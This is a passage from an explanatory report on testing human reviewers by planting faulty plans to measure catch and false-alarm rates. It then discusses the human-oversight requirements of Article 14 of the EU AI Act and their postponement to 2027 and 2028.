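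These calculations assume that planted faults are as hard to catch as real ones, which may not be true. Planted faults may be easier to catch, because people plant the faults they can think of, and reviewers can think of them too. They may also be harder to catch, if a tester makes them unusually subtle to challenge the reviewers. If reviewers caught only 20% of real faults, 40 of the 50 would pass instead of 30.

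One remedy is to reuse real faults. Some of the mammograms in Evans and colleagues' study showed visible cancers that doctors had found only at a later screening. A company could likewise reuse old plans that reviewers approved but that turned out to rest on a false premise. But a reviewer has already missed each of these faults, so they are probably harder to catch than average. Mixing reused and newly invented faults, and measuring the catch rate for each separately, would show how much the rate depends on the kind of fault.

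The company should also avoid planting so many faults that they stop being rare. Planting 30 faulty plans among 10,000 would raise the share of faulty plans from 0.5% to 0.8%, which reviewers would hardly notice. Planting 30 among 300 would make more than a tenth of the plans faulty, and reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the faults than usual.

A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejected 40% of all plans at random would catch about 40% of the planted faults. The company should record how many sound plans its reviewers reject because they think a premise is false, and how often reviewers run a query before deciding. It should be cautious about scoring individuals, because if ten reviewers share 30 planted faults, each sees about three, which is too few to tell a careful reviewer from a lucky one.

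### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's main law on AI. Article 14 deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, and names automation bias. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
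- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. This rule comes closest to a premise check, but two people who look only at the same poor image could make the same mistake.

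None of this is binding yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay is partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that explain how to comply.

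The stand-alone systems are those the Act lists in an annex, such as AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that deletes a company's unused storage would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to it even after 2027.

Article 14 does not require anyone to measure the catch rate, and it sets no minimum. A provider could explain automation bias in its instructions, and the company using the system could train its staff to recognize it, without either learning how many faults the staff miss. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, such training reduced only one of the two kinds of error. The EU's aviation rules are stricter about measurement, because they require threat image projection systems to record how each screener responds.
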